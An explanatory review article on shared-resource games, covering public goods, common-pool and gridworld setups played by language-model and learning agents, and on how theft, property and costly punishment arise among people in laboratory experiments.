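# Theft and punishment among language-model agents in shared-resource games

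## Shared-resource games and the agents that play them

A shared-resource game is a simplified model of a situation in which several parties depend on something none of them owns alone, such as a fishery, a pasture, or a fund that everybody pays into. Each player gains by taking more or giving less, but the group does worse as more players do so. Economists use these games to study people, and computer scientists use them to study software that learns. In the past few years, researchers have also used language models as players.

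A language-model agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly reads a description of its situation and chooses an action. Researchers place a group of these agents in a game and see whether they cooperate, use up the resource, take from one another, or give up some of their own resources to punish others. Most experiments use a public goods game, a common-pool resource game or a gridworld, and the rules of each determine what agents can do to one another.

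### The public goods game

In a public goods game every player starts the round with the same sum and decides how much of it to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all the players, including any who gave nothing. A player's payoff is

payoff = (e − c) + m × C / N

where e is the starting sum (the endowment), c is what this player contributed, C is what all the players contributed together, m is the multiplier and N is the number of players. The multiplier has to lie between 1 and N. Above 1, each token in the pot creates more than a token for the group. Below N, the giver's own share of what that token creates is less than the token it gave up.

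*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a game with seven players, 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6. Each contributed token is worth 1.6 tokens to the group and about 0.23 to the player who gave it. Players also have a separate allowance of 20 tokens a round, which they can spend on rewarding or punishing others. The payoffs below assume that everyone plays in the same group and leaves the allowance unspent.

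| What the seven players do | Payoff of a player who gives 20 | Payoff of a player who gives 0 |
|---|---|---|
| All give 20 | 0 + 32 + 20 = 52 | – |
| Six give 20, one gives 0 | 0 + 27.4 + 20 = 47.4 | 20 + 27.4 + 20 = 67.4 |
| One gives 20, six give 0 | 0 + 4.6 + 20 = 24.6 | 20 + 4.6 + 20 = 44.6 |
| Nobody gives | – | 20 + 0 + 20 = 40 |

A player is 15.4 tokens better off giving nothing, whatever the other six do. If all seven give nothing, each gets 40 tokens instead of the 52 they could have had. Game theorists call this outcome the Nash equilibrium because no player can gain by changing only its own choice.

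Free riding, the behaviour in the right-hand column, means benefiting from a shared good while contributing little or nothing to it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues count a player who gives 5 tokens or fewer as a free rider and one who gives 15 or more as a high contributor, so a player who gives 10 is neither. The argument for giving nothing applies to a single round taken by itself, but their game runs for 15 rounds, and a player who gives in one round may lead others to give in later ones.

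### The common pool

A common-pool resource exists before anyone contributes, and the players decide how much to take out. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) define such a resource by two properties. It is difficult or impossible to keep others away from it, and every unit that one user takes leaves less for the rest. A renewable resource has a stock (the fish in the lake) and a flow (the new fish each season), and the flow depends on how much stock remains. Over-harvesting means taking more than the stock can replace, or more than a rule allows.

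The arithmetic is simplest in GovSim, a simulation for language-model agents introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024). Five fishers share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches at the same time, and the remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. If each fisher takes 10 tons, 50 remain and grow back to 100, so they can fish at this rate indefinitely. If each takes 12 tons, 40 remain and double to 80. The second month's catch leaves 20, which double to 40. In the third month the five try to take 60 tons and empty the lake, which can't recover because the simulation treats any stock below 5 tons as permanently dead.

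Real fish do not double on schedule. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, use the standard equations of fisheries economics:

one agent's catch = a × effort × R

R⁺ = R − everyone's catch (never below zero)

next round's R = R⁺ + r × R⁺ × (1 − R⁺ / K)

R is the stock at the start of the round and R⁺ is the stock left after fishing. Effort runs from 0 to 1, a is fishing efficiency, r is the growth rate and K is the most fish the lake can hold. The last line is logistic growth. Regrowth is low when there are few fish to breed or little room for more, and it peaks when the lake is half full. In a lake that holds up to 300 fish and is shared by ten agents, the peak is 45 new fish a round in a rich environment (r = 0.6) and 15 in a harsh one (r = 0.2).

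In this example, a is 0.05 and the rich lake starts with 195 fish. The ten agents can all fish at an effort of about 0.46 or all fish at maximum effort.

| Round | Stock, effort 0.46 | Catch per agent | Stock, effort 1 | Catch per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 195 | 4.5 | 195 | 9.8 |
| 2 | 195 | 4.5 | 137 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 195 | 4.5 | 100 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 195 | 4.5 | 75 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 195 | 4.5 | 57 | 2.9 |

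The greedy group's total catch stays ahead until the eighth round, when the cautious group overtakes it with 36 fish per agent against 33.5. By then the greedy group's lake is down to about 27 fish. Under the game's equations, a group that takes more than r / (1 + r) of the stock every round will drive it towards zero. That limit is 37.5% in the rich lake and under 17% in the harsh one, so a rate of fishing that the rich lake can sustain may deplete the harsh one.

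If nine agents keep to 0.46 while one fishes at full effort, that one catches 9.8 fish instead of 4.5, and the next round starts with about 190 fish in the lake instead of 195. This is another form of free riding, because the one agent keeps the whole gain while all ten share the loss.

Gupta and colleagues add a requirement that each agent eat a fixed amount every round. An agent dies if its accumulated wealth falls below zero, so it can also starve by fishing too little. The agents see how hard the other villagers fished and how well those villagers did, but not the game's equations. GovSim's prompt, by contrast, includes the doubling rule and a worked example, so an agent there could calculate the safe catch.

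### The gridworld

A gridworld places the resource on a map of squares, where agents move around, gather what they find and act on nearby agents. Many of these worlds descend from Sugarscape, a model that Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell presented in the 1990s. *Simulation of emergence in artificial societies* (2021) describes its rules. An agent moves to the square with the most sugar within its range of vision, takes all of it, and then burns some of its store at its own metabolic rate. If the store reaches zero, the agent dies. Sugar grows back one unit at a time until the square is full. The agents follow these fixed rules and make no other decisions.

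In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) kept the agents' need for energy but used a language model instead of a rule to choose their actions. The map is 30 by 30 squares. An agent uses 2 units of energy to take a step, 1 to stand still and 150 to produce an offspring, and gains 50 by walking onto an energy source. It sees only the squares around it. It can share energy with an agent in view or attack that agent, which kills the target and gives its energy to the attacker.

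*Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kumar, Saito and colleagues, 2026) uses a smaller world in which stealing and killing are separate actions. Six agents in two teams of three share a 6-by-6 map for 40 turns, and each sees only the 3-by-3 block of squares centred on it. They gather wood, stone and gems and deposit them in their team's building project. An agent can also give resources to another agent, try to steal one unit (40% chance of success), attack (25% chance of eliminating the target), send messages or rest. Every ten turns, a rule in the program called the "Overseer" removes the agent that has deposited the least.

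All six agents choose their actions at once. The program then carries out attacks first, thefts second, and moving, gathering and depositing last. An agent that tries to deposit its last piece of wood can therefore lose it to a neighbour that steals from it on the same turn.

A gridworld can also contain a common pool. In the commons game of Perolat and colleagues, the players share apples, which regrow faster when more uneaten apples are nearby. Once the players have eaten every apple in a patch, none grow there again until the game restarts.

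### How an agent takes its turn

The sample prompt that Masumori and Ikegami print shows how a language-model agent takes a turn. A fixed text gives the rules and how much energy actions use. A second text, new every turn, describes the agent's current situation. In the sample, an energy source is one square east and one north, another agent is one square west and two north, and the agent has 343 units of energy and has not been attacked. The second text also includes any messages from neighbours and the notes the model wrote to itself on its last three turns. The model writes a summary and some "thoughts", then fills in a form with its next move, any energy to share, any agent to attack, a message and a new note. Ordinary code reads the form, updates the map and assembles the next prompt.

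Small differences in what an agent can do in a turn change the game. Here an agent can move and attack in the same turn. Kumar and colleagues allow only one action per turn, so an agent that tries to steal gives up a turn of gathering.

In a public goods game, the text is mostly a record of past rounds. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' study, agents read the rules, their own last five rounds and an anonymous record of what everyone did, then reply with their reasoning and a number. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) uses a similar format but includes an instruction to consider the incentives for cooperation and free riding. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately left out any hint about goals or norms.

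Some agents have more software around the model. Mosquera, Pinzón and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?*, describe each object on an apple-gathering map in a sentence with coordinates and give the model the descriptions of the ten nearest objects. They keep older observations in a searchable store. The model picks a broad command, such as going to a position or immobilising a named player, and code breaks the command into single steps.

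A reinforcement-learning agent gets to its choice by another road. It learns a policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) by trial and error from numerical reward, without language. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained such agents on Gathering, a game in which two players collect apples for one point each. The agent receives a small window of coloured pixels and has eight actions: step in four directions, turn left or right, fire a beam, or stand still. A beam that hits a rival twice removes it from the game for a while. For each action a neural network estimates Q, the total future reward to expect after taking it. The agent usually takes the action with the highest Q and sometimes a random one, and it corrects its estimates from what happens:

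Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [ reward + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the situation, a is the action and s′ is the situation that follows. The bracketed term is the error, the difference between what the agent now has reason to expect and what it expected before, and α sets how far each error shifts the estimate. The discount γ, 0.99 in Gathering, makes later rewards count for less, so an apple 100 steps away is worth about 0.37 of an apple now. The agent starts by acting at random and learns this way over millions of steps.

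In Gathering, hitting a rival with the beam earns no points, so if a trained agent fires often, the only explanation the game offers is competition for the apples. The behaviour of a language-model agent can't be explained so directly. Playing the game does not change the model, and anything it learns during play is held in its prompt. Any stated goal also comes from the prompt. GovSim's prompt gives each fisher the goal of optimising its long-run income, while Masumori and Ikegami state no goal. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) points out that a model told it is in a "public goods game" is likely to recognise the game from its training data. Its choices may then reflect the payoffs or what people have written about such games.

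### Where theft and punishment come in

Theft means taking, without consent, what another agent already holds. It is impossible in the basic public goods game because players cannot take the tokens that others keep. It is also impossible in a simple common-pool fishing game, where players can take only uncaught fish, which belong to no one, and in Gathering, where an apple turns into a point as soon as a player picks it up.

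Both kinds of game create a motive to punish. In the first table, the lone free rider leaves with 67.4 tokens and the six contributors leave with 47.4 each. Under the rules of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, each token spent on punishment takes three from its target. If each of the six contributors spends one token, the free rider loses 18, more than the 15.4 it gained by not contributing.

Agents in gridworlds hold resources that others can steal. In the world of Kumar and colleagues, an agent standing on wood gets one unit for certain by gathering and 0.4 of a unit on average by stealing. But stealing also sets a rival back, which matters because the Overseer removes whoever has deposited least. The stakes are higher where an attack takes everything the victim has. The agent in the sample prompt has 343 units of energy, so killing it would yield nearly as much energy as seven energy sources.

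Some gridworlds have a purpose-built penalty, and others do not. In HarvestPatch, an apple-gathering game in *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020), a player can give up one point to fire a beam that takes 50 from its target, whether or not the target has done anything wrong. In *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game*, Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a public goods game in which agents can "punish" but not "steal", alongside a gridworld in which they can "steal" and "attack" but not "punish". An agent in that gridworld can penalise a thief only by robbing or attacking it, which are the same moves an unprovoked aggressor would use.

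## What counts as theft, and how property arises among people

An act is theft only if something one agent already holds passes to another without the holder's agreement. Agents in shared-resource games can harm one another in several other ways that look similar.

| Act | Example | Is it theft? |
|---|---|---|
| Free riding | A player gives nothing to the pot and receives an equal share of it | No. The rules give every player that share |
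| Over-harvesting | A fisher takes 12 tons where the lake can bear 10 | No. Nobody held the fish |
| Robbery by force | An agent kills a neighbour and receives its energy | Yes, by violence |
| Attack without gain | An agent kills a neighbour that holds nothing | No. Nothing changes hands |
| Punishment by confiscation | A group takes a fine from a player who broke its rules | Not if the player accepted the rules beforehand |

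Confiscation is the hardest of these to classify. In the public goods game of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, a punished player's lost tokens disappear, so nobody has taken them. But if the punisher keeps what it seizes, the victim loses exactly what it would lose to a thief. If the group had no agreed rule about fines, an observer can tell punishment from theft only by whether the taker targets agents that did something wrong and stops taking from them once they stop doing it.

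### Possession and property

The word "holds" in the definition refers to possession, not property. *Possession is Nine-Tenths of the Law* (Fabbri, Rizzolli and Maruotti, 2020) describes possession as a relationship between a person and a thing, and property as a relationship between people regarding a thing. An agent carrying three units of wood possesses them whatever the other agents think, but the wood is its property only if the others recognise its claim. After a theft, the thief possesses the wood, but the victim still has the claim.

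Some economists define property in a way that does not capture this difference. Yoram Barzel defined an economic property right as a person's expected ability to consume a good or trade it. Wilson (2015), in *Further Towards a Theory of the Emergence of Property*, objects that this definition would give a mugger a property right in the bag he steals.

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that without a common power there is no law, and that without law there is no injustice and no property, only what each person can get and for as long as he can keep it. On that view, an agent that takes another's wood in a gridworld with no rules has not stolen it. If theft is defined by possession alone, researchers can count it from the first turn, because the program always stores who holds what. But they can't tell from the count whether any of the agents regarded the taking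 as wrong.

People seem to regard theft as wrong almost at once. Wilson reviews four experiments in which 480 people played for money in virtual worlds, with instructions that avoided moral language. The players typed 175,143 words to one another, and 397 of them were "steal" or a form of it, about 50 times the word's frequency in a large collection of American English. Wilson grants that this choice of word can't show that property arose from nothing, because the players came from a world that already enforces property.

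They did not call every loss theft, though. Economist Writing Every Day's *Chat Transcripts from Property Experiments* (2023), a post by a co-author of a related experiment, describes players who created goods that others could copy. Those who had never had protection against copying did not call it theft. One player who had lost that protection demanded that another player stop reselling his colours, and threatened to stop making them. Copying leaves the maker with the original, so it isn't theft by the definition above either.

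### Hard cases

Suppose an agent has been tending a patch of apples, eating few enough that they regrow, and another agent takes the last one. If agents hold only what they carry, nobody held the apple, and the newcomer has over-harvested. If the group treats a patch as belonging to whoever tends it, the newcomer has violated the first agent's property. A court faced the same problem in *Pierson v. Post*, an American case of 1805. Post was chasing a fox across a beach when Pierson, who knew about the chase, killed it. The New York Supreme Court decided that Pierson possessed the fox because he had it in hand, and that Post's pursuit was not enough. By that standard, tending a patch does not give an agent possession of its apples, so a researcher who calls the taking theft needs evidence that the agents themselves treat the patch as somebody's.

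Killing an agent for its energy is robbery, because the killer ends up with energy that the victim held. In Masumori and Ikegami's gridworld, the program transfers the victim's energy to the killer after every kill, so an agent that attacked to remove a threat would gain just as much as one that attacked to eat. The motive for a robbery therefore can't be inferred from the transfer. One could look for it by comparing how often agents attack rich and poor neighbours, provided that they can see how much energy those neighbours have.

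A "steal" action can also bring the thief nothing. In the gridworld of Kumar and colleagues, 40% of attempts succeed, so ten attempts on agents that have something to steal will move about four units. The six or so that fail still count as attempted thefts. Attempts are therefore the better measure of what agents choose to do, though successes better measure victims' losses.

Theft doesn't have to benefit the thief, either. One player in Wilson's transcripts took another's red items and put them in a third person's house. When the victim asked why, the answer was "just because". The victim called this stealing, and it is also theft under the definition, since the items passed from one person to another without consent.

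Possession and property conflict most directly when someone takes back stolen goods. The thief now holds the goods, so by possession alone the recovery is a second theft, and a program that logs only transfers will count it as one. Whether a taking is a recovery depends on what happened earlier. The same difficulty arises with retaliation, in which an agent harms another because that agent harmed it first. In one of Wilson's groups, a player broke an agreement and boasted about it. The others agreed to "steal" only from that player, and according to Wilson they kept to the plan. A count of takings would make this group look more lawless just as it began to enforce its rule.

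### Hobbes's argument and the rival account

Hobbes also explained why attacks would spread. People without a ruler are close enough in strength that anyone can kill anyone else, and some will attack for gain or glory. A person who only wants to keep what he has can't be sure who they are. If he waits, they may grow stronger, so it is safer to strike first, and his neighbours have the same reason to strike at him. Insecurity can therefore produce violence among people who would all have preferred peace. Hobbes concluded that only a ruler with the power to punish everyone could end the violence. *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation built around this argument, in which language-model agents rob one another and later submit to a sovereign.

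Samuel Pufendorf, a German jurist writing a generation later, held that people introduced the distinction between mine and yours to prevent quarrels. David Hume argued in 1740 that property is a convention by which each person leaves the others' goods alone, expecting them to do the same. In his view, the rule gains force slowly, as people experience the trouble that breaking it causes.

The Hawk–Dove game, which biologists devised to study fights between animals, shows how such a convention could hold without a ruler. Two players want the same asset, worth 10. A Hawk fights for it, while a Dove gives way to a Hawk and shares with another Dove. If two Hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning 10 or losing 20 through injury, for an average of −5.

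| Own choice | Opponent plays Hawk | Opponent plays Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −5 | 10 |
| Dove | 0 | 5 |

If nothing distinguishes the players, the stable outcome is for each to play Hawk half the time, and they average 2.5. Now suppose one of them already holds the asset. If holders always play Hawk and newcomers always play Dove, there are no fights, and someone who is the holder half the time averages 5. A player in this group who always played Hawk would get 10 as a holder and −5 as a newcomer, an average of 2.5. Always playing Dove would also average 2.5. So each player does best by respecting possession as long as the others do. Biologists call this the bourgeois convention.

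By the same arithmetic, a group would avoid fights just as well if holders always gave way to newcomers, or if blue players gave way to red. The game explains why a group might settle on some convention, but not why it would settle on the one that favors holders.

Fabbri and colleagues tested this with people. Some participants received tokens as a gift, and others won them in a treasure hunt or a competition that took hard work. In control groups, players had different colour labels and nobody started with possession. When one player had possession, every group that settled on a convention settled on respecting the holder, which is known as the bourgeois convention. Groups coordinated best when the holder had earned the tokens. Adults have lived under property law, but animals haven't, and a survey that Fabbri and colleagues cite found the bourgeois convention in 84 species and its opposite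 in one.

### Stealing and trading in the laboratory

In Hawk–Dove, a player can only fight or give way. Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson (2010), in *Exchange, Theft, and the Social Formation of Property*, gave people a small economy in which they could produce, trade, talk and steal. Each of eight players had a field, which produced red and blue items, and a house, which turned items into cash at the end of the period. Half the players were better at making red items and half at making blue. Working alone, a player could earn 30 or 26 cents a period, depending on type. If two players specialised and traded at the competitive price, they could earn 90 and 80 cents.

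The players had to discover for themselves that they could drag items into and out of other people's houses. Each removal appeared in red in a chat room that everyone could read. The game did not penalize taking items, and the experimenters did not enforce ownership.

Some groups established property anyway. Their players saw how much they could gain from trade, persuaded one another that everyone would benefit if nobody stole, and then behaved accordingly. Talk achieved little when players didn't act on it. In one exchange that Wilson quotes, a player proposed specialising and splitting the goods as "the right way", and the other replied that she had been doing that until he started stealing. In another group, three players offered a persistent thief whatever he needed, and he told them to stop whining.

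Kimbrough and colleagues also ran versions in which players could protect their goods, but these options made outcomes worse on average. This suggests that insecurity was not the whole problem, since a means of defence should then have helped.

Kimbrough (2010), in *Learning to respect property by refashioning theft into trade*, made the earlier experiment harder by putting all eight players together from the start, instead of letting them get to know each other in pairs before the groups merged. In five of the six sessions the players invented what Kimbrough calls "mutual taking". Under this rule, as one player quoted by Wilson described it, the fields were fair game, nobody should take anything from a house, and anyone with goods to share could leave them in a field. Trade then crowded out theft. Dragging an item out of a neighbour's field was part of a trade, because the neighbour had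 left it there to be taken. In a group without the rule, the same mouse movement was stealing, so counting removals doesn't measure how many thefts occurred.

Kimbrough had first tried to predict the result with simple software agents, which returned favours and shifted towards whatever behaviour worked better. The predictions failed because people invented a rule the agents did not have. When Kimbrough added the rule to the agents' options, they adopted it and again behaved like the human players.

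People also moved from taking to exchange when the resource was food. In *Experimental Tests of the Tolerated Theft and Risk-Reduction Theories of Resource Exchange* (Kaplan, Schniter and colleagues, 2018), people foraged separately and had good and bad luck at different times. They could give food away, try to take it, or resist a taker, which left both sides worse off. Many began by taking, then shifted over time to giving and receiving in turn, although the instructions had not suggested it. "Tolerated theft" is the idea that a well-supplied holder lets others take food because defending it would mean losing more than the food is worth. *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Garbus and Pollack, 2023) reports something similar among learning agents that have no stealing action.

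### Whalers' rules

The best figures on how often people interfere with one another's goods come from an experiment about whaling. The legal scholar Robert Ellickson argued that whalers of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, far from any court, developed rules to suit their prey. British crews hunting slow right whales followed "fast-fish, loose-fish", under which a boat owned a whale only while the two were fastened together, and anyone could take a whale that escaped. Staying attached to a sperm whale was dangerous because it was faster and could drag a boat under, so American crews hunting sperm whales adopted "iron holds the whale", under which the first boat to harpoon a whale kept its claim as long as it kept up the chase.

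Wilson, Jaworski and colleagues (2012), in *The Ecological and Civil Mainsprings of Property*, tested this on 144 students in 24 groups of six. Each student moved a stick figure around a screen and threw lines at moving circles, each worth a dollar in half the groups and 60 cents in the other half. In the slow-prey version, a first throw succeeded 75% of the time. Hauling in a circle took five seconds, during which anyone nearby could throw a line at it too. If two players caught the same dollar circle, each got 25 cents and the other 50 cents disappeared. The circles came back every period whatever the players did, so over-harvesting was impossible.

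If both lines have a 75% chance of success, the second player can expect about 33 cents from a dollar circle, a profit of 23 cents after paying 10 cents for the line. The first player's expected catch falls from 75 cents to 33. The students called this stealing, but whether it is theft depends on whether a line counts as holding the circle, which the whalers' rules were meant to settle.

| Group | Second strikes per period, last six periods with this prey |
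|---|---|
| Slow prey, three orderly groups | 1.8 |
| Slow prey, three disorderly groups | 8.0 |
| Fast prey, six groups (adjusted for the extra throws fast prey needs) | 4.3 |
| Slow prey, six groups of considerate players | about 1.6 |
| Slow prey, six groups of inconsiderate players | about 4.9 |

In each of the three orderly groups, a player proposed a version of fast-fish, loose-fish in the chat soon after the six came together. One worded it "first tagged first served". But all the groups could talk, so these three may simply have contained people who were willing to agree.

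In a follow-up, the researchers sorted students into groups without telling them. Twelve students at a time started in pairs, then the researchers put the three pairs with the fewest second strikes in one group and the other three in another. Members of the considerate groups interfered with each other about a third as often as members of the inconsiderate groups. With only six groups of each kind, the difference could be chance (p = 0.066). One of the inconsiderate groups went from 12 second strikes in its first period together to one by the time the prey changed.

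When the slow prey became fast without warning, second strikes in the considerate groups stopped falling and began to rise. This change in trend was statistically significant in three of the six groups. Players in one session were reminiscing about the old rules towards the end, but the groups did not reliably switch to the "iron holds the whale" rule. The experiment supports Ellickson's claim that people can make a rule of capture without a court, but not the claim that they will replace it when conditions change, at least within about half an hour.

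### How far the experiments answer Hobbes

Groups in several of these experiments established property without a ruler, which is hard to reconcile with the view that only a state can create it. But none of these groups was in Hobbes's state of nature. In the experiments with fields and houses, the experimenters expelled anyone who made threats and withheld that person's earnings. Players could not injure each other, and those who lost everything in the game still received seven dollars for attending. Hobbes's reason for striking first, that you might be killed if you wait, hardly applies.

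The disorderly groups support his view, as do some experiments on the later effects of insecurity. Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson, in *Historical Property Rights, Sociality, and the Emergence of Impersonal Exchange*, found that a history of unenforced property rights made it harder for players to build the relationships they needed for specialisation and long-distance trade. Smith, Skarbek and Wilson, in *Anarchy, Groups, and Conflict*, gave people a commodity they could use to earn money, plunder others or guard against plunder. Allowing them to pool it in groups did not increase cooperation and may have worsened conflict.

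Evidence from outside the laboratory also suggests that the state matters. Fabbri et al. (2024), who regard laboratory experiments on property as too artificial to settle much, compared villages in Benin that had received formal land titles with villages that had not. Villagers decided how much to take from an anonymous stranger in another village, and those in villages with titles took roughly 12% less. The effect came from people who held titled land and could reach the courts more easily, although the stranger in the game had no way to take them to court.

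## Costly punishment and what it does among people

Most shared-resource games have no courts or police. A player who wants to stop another from free riding or over-harvesting can usually do so only by giving up some of its own resources to make the offender poorer. Economists have studied this for over thirty years, mostly with students who play for money. Many people pay to punish even when they can't gain anything by it, but their groups don't always end up richer.

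### What counts as costly punishment

Costly punishment means giving up some of one's own resources to reduce another player's. In several of the experiments with people, as in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' study, the punisher spends 1 token to remove 3 from the target.

The definition doesn't specify what the target did or why the punisher paid. Suppose that player A gave 20 tokens this round, B gave 10 and C gave nothing. If A pays to reduce C's earnings, A is punishing a free rider. If C pays to reduce A's earnings, C is engaging in antisocial punishment. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) defines this as punishing someone who contributed at least as much as the punisher. Because the definition compares the target with the punisher rather than with the group, C would also be punishing antisocially by targeting B, who gave only half of its tokens.

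A player retaliates when it harms another player for harming or reporting it. If C, a free rider, strikes A, a contributor, because A struck C a round earlier, the act is both retaliation and antisocial punishment. A may also strike C out of revenge, but a researcher who looks only at contributions would record that as punishment of a free rider.

Spite is harming someone for its own sake or to come out ahead of them. When C can spend 1 token to remove 3 of A's, each token C spends shifts the difference between their holdings by 2 tokens in C's favor, whatever A did. If 1 token removed only 1, spending it would not change the difference.

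Self-defence stops an attack or theft that is under way, so the defender can immediately save more than it gives up by acting. A gridworld agent that disables a robber, for example, keeps its own wood. In the public goods game, players punish after contributions are final, so punishing can't recover anything they lost in that round.

### Deterring one free rider in a group of seven

In the seven-player game, a player who withholds all 20 tokens gains 15.4. Five punishment tokens would remove only 15, so it takes six to make withholding unprofitable. The punishers lose 6 tokens and the target loses 18, which leaves the group 24 tokens poorer.

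The free riding cost the group only 12 tokens, since the 20 withheld tokens would have become 32. The punishment cost it another 24, tripling the loss for that round. The group recovers those 24 tokens only if the target contributes afterwards, which takes two rounds at a gain of 12 tokens a round.

Each of the other six players receives about 4.6 tokens a round from the reformed player's contribution. A player who paid all 6 punishment tokens alone would recover them in two rounds. With ten rounds left, that player would come out about 40 tokens ahead, while the five who paid nothing would come out about 46 ahead. Letting others pay for punishment while benefiting from the cooperation it secures is called second-order free riding. If all six wait for someone else to pay, nobody punishes and the original free rider keeps free riding.

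The six players could split the cost at 1 token each. All six payments would then be needed, because five tokens are not enough, and a player who knew that the other five would pay should pay too. But the players decide simultaneously, so they can't know this. In the last round there is no later cooperation to secure, so a player who cares only about its own tokens won't pay, whatever the others do. A free rider who foresees this won't expect punishment in the last round. Punishing in the round before it would then bring no benefit either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

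A lone punisher does worse in a larger group, because each member's share of a reformed player's contribution is smaller. The figures below assume that each token spent on punishment removes 3 tokens from the punished player. The multiplier on contributions is 1.5 for the group of three and 1.6 for the others.

| Group size | Gain from withholding 20 tokens | Punishment tokens needed | Other members' gain per round, each, if the target reforms | Rounds for a lone punisher to recover the cost |
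|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| 4 | 12 | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| 7 | 15.4 | 6 | 4.6 | 2 |
| 12 | 17.3 | 6 | 2.7 | 3 |

Much of the evidence about people comes from groups of three or four, where a single determined player can make punishment pay almost immediately.

### Partners and strangers

*Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) reports the experiment that set the pattern for later ones. Players in groups of four each received 20 tokens a round, and every token a player put in the shared pot paid 0.4 tokens to each member. After seeing what the others had given, a player could assign them points, each of which removed 10% of the target's earnings for the round. The first point cost 1 token and further points cost more, so that ten points for one person cost 30 tokens in total. The instructions used neutral words and never mentioned punishment.

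A lone free rider among three full contributors would earn 44 tokens, instead of 32 by contributing fully. If each of the three assigned the free rider one punishment point, the free rider would lose 13.2 tokens, which is more than the 12 gained by not contributing.

Some groups, the "partners", stayed together for ten rounds, while the "strangers" joined new groups every round. Even partners could not build individual reputations, because the computer shuffled the order in which it listed contributions. The players knew when the game would end, so by the backward reasoning described above, purely selfish players should neither have punished nor contributed.

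| Average contribution, out of 20 | Without punishment | With punishment | Last round without | Last round with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Partners | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the last round, 82.5% of the partners gave everything they had when punishment was allowed, while 53% of the same people gave nothing when it wasn't. Everyone played under both sets of rules. Contributions jumped as soon as the experimenters introduced punishment, so evidently many players expected free riders to be punished.

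A partner who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points, which removed about two thirds of their earnings for that round. People who gave more than average also received a few points, but the number did not rise with the size of their contribution. When partners punished someone who had held back tokens, the target gave more in the next round 89% of the time, by 4.6 tokens on average.

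In round one, groups with punishment earned about 40% less than groups without it. The groups with punishment were ahead by the fourth round among partners and by the ninth among strangers.

Strangers had a very small chance of meeting again, so one could still argue that they punished in the hope of benefiting later. Fehr and Gächter therefore ran two more sessions in which no two people met twice, and told the players so. People punished free riders as heavily as before, including in the last round, and contributions did not differ significantly from those of the ordinary strangers. Fehr and Gächter again ruled out repeat meetings in a follow-up published in 2002, and contributions fell without punishment and rose quickly with it. They called the behaviour "altruistic punishment" because a reformed free rider would benefit only groups that the punisher was not in.

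### Whether the group ends up richer

Higher contributions do not necessarily make a group better off, because its members also pay for the punishment. *Why punishment is worth it in the end* (Yong, 2008) describes an experiment in which Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton tested whether playing more rounds changes this. The 207 participants played in fixed groups of three for either 10 or 50 rounds. Each token put in the pot paid half a token to every member, and each token spent on punishment took 3 tokens from the person punished.

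In the ten-round games, players who could punish contributed 3.6 tokens more per round than players who couldn't, but earned 4.7 fewer. In the fifty-round games, they contributed 9.6 more and earned about 3 more. Each contributed token creates half a token of extra wealth, so the additional contributions in the short games were worth about 1.8 tokens per player per round, and punishment must have cost around 6.5. In the long games, the additional contributions were worth 4.8 and punishment cost less than 2.

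Players who knew they had fifty rounds ahead gave more and punished less from the start, so some of the savings came in the early rounds. According to *The benefits of punishment* (2008), a University of Nottingham account, the possibility of punishment was enough to keep people cooperating over many rounds. In the fiftieth round, though, average earnings dropped sharply as some players gave less and others punished them.

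Fehr and Gächter's partners, who stayed in the same group throughout, had a net gain from punishment within ten rounds, so fifty rounds are not always necessary. A group loses earnings while it establishes the threat of punishment and benefits from the threat later, so studies of short games will tend to make punishment look wasteful.

Whether punishment benefits a group depends on whether players see correctly who contributed. In long games run by Ambrus and Greiner (2011), harsher punishment raised both contributions and net earnings when this information was accurate. When it was imperfect, an ordinary punishment option reduced net earnings, even in the long run. A very severe option left people about as well off as having no punishment, because the gain from extra cooperation only just covered the cost of punishing. A group with poor information can punish someone who did contribute,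 who then has less reason to contribute again.

### Choosing to join a group that punishes

In all of these experiments, the experimenters chose the rules. *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007) reports an experiment by Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach in which players could choose which rules to play under. The experiment was first published in 2006, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues modeled their game on it.

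Eighty-four people played for 30 rounds in populations of twelve. At the start of each round, every player joined either a group whose members could reward or punish one another, called a sanctioning institution, or a group without those options. Each group then played its own public goods game with a multiplier of 1.6. Spending 1 token on punishment took 3 tokens from the target, and spending 1 token on a reward gave the target 1.

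| | Sanctioning institution | Group without sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of players, first round | 36.9% | 63.1% |
| Average earnings, first round | 38.1 | 44.4 |
| Free riders' earnings, first round | 30.2 | 49.7 |
| Share of players, last round | 92.9% | 7.1% |
| Average contribution, last round | 19.4 | 0 |

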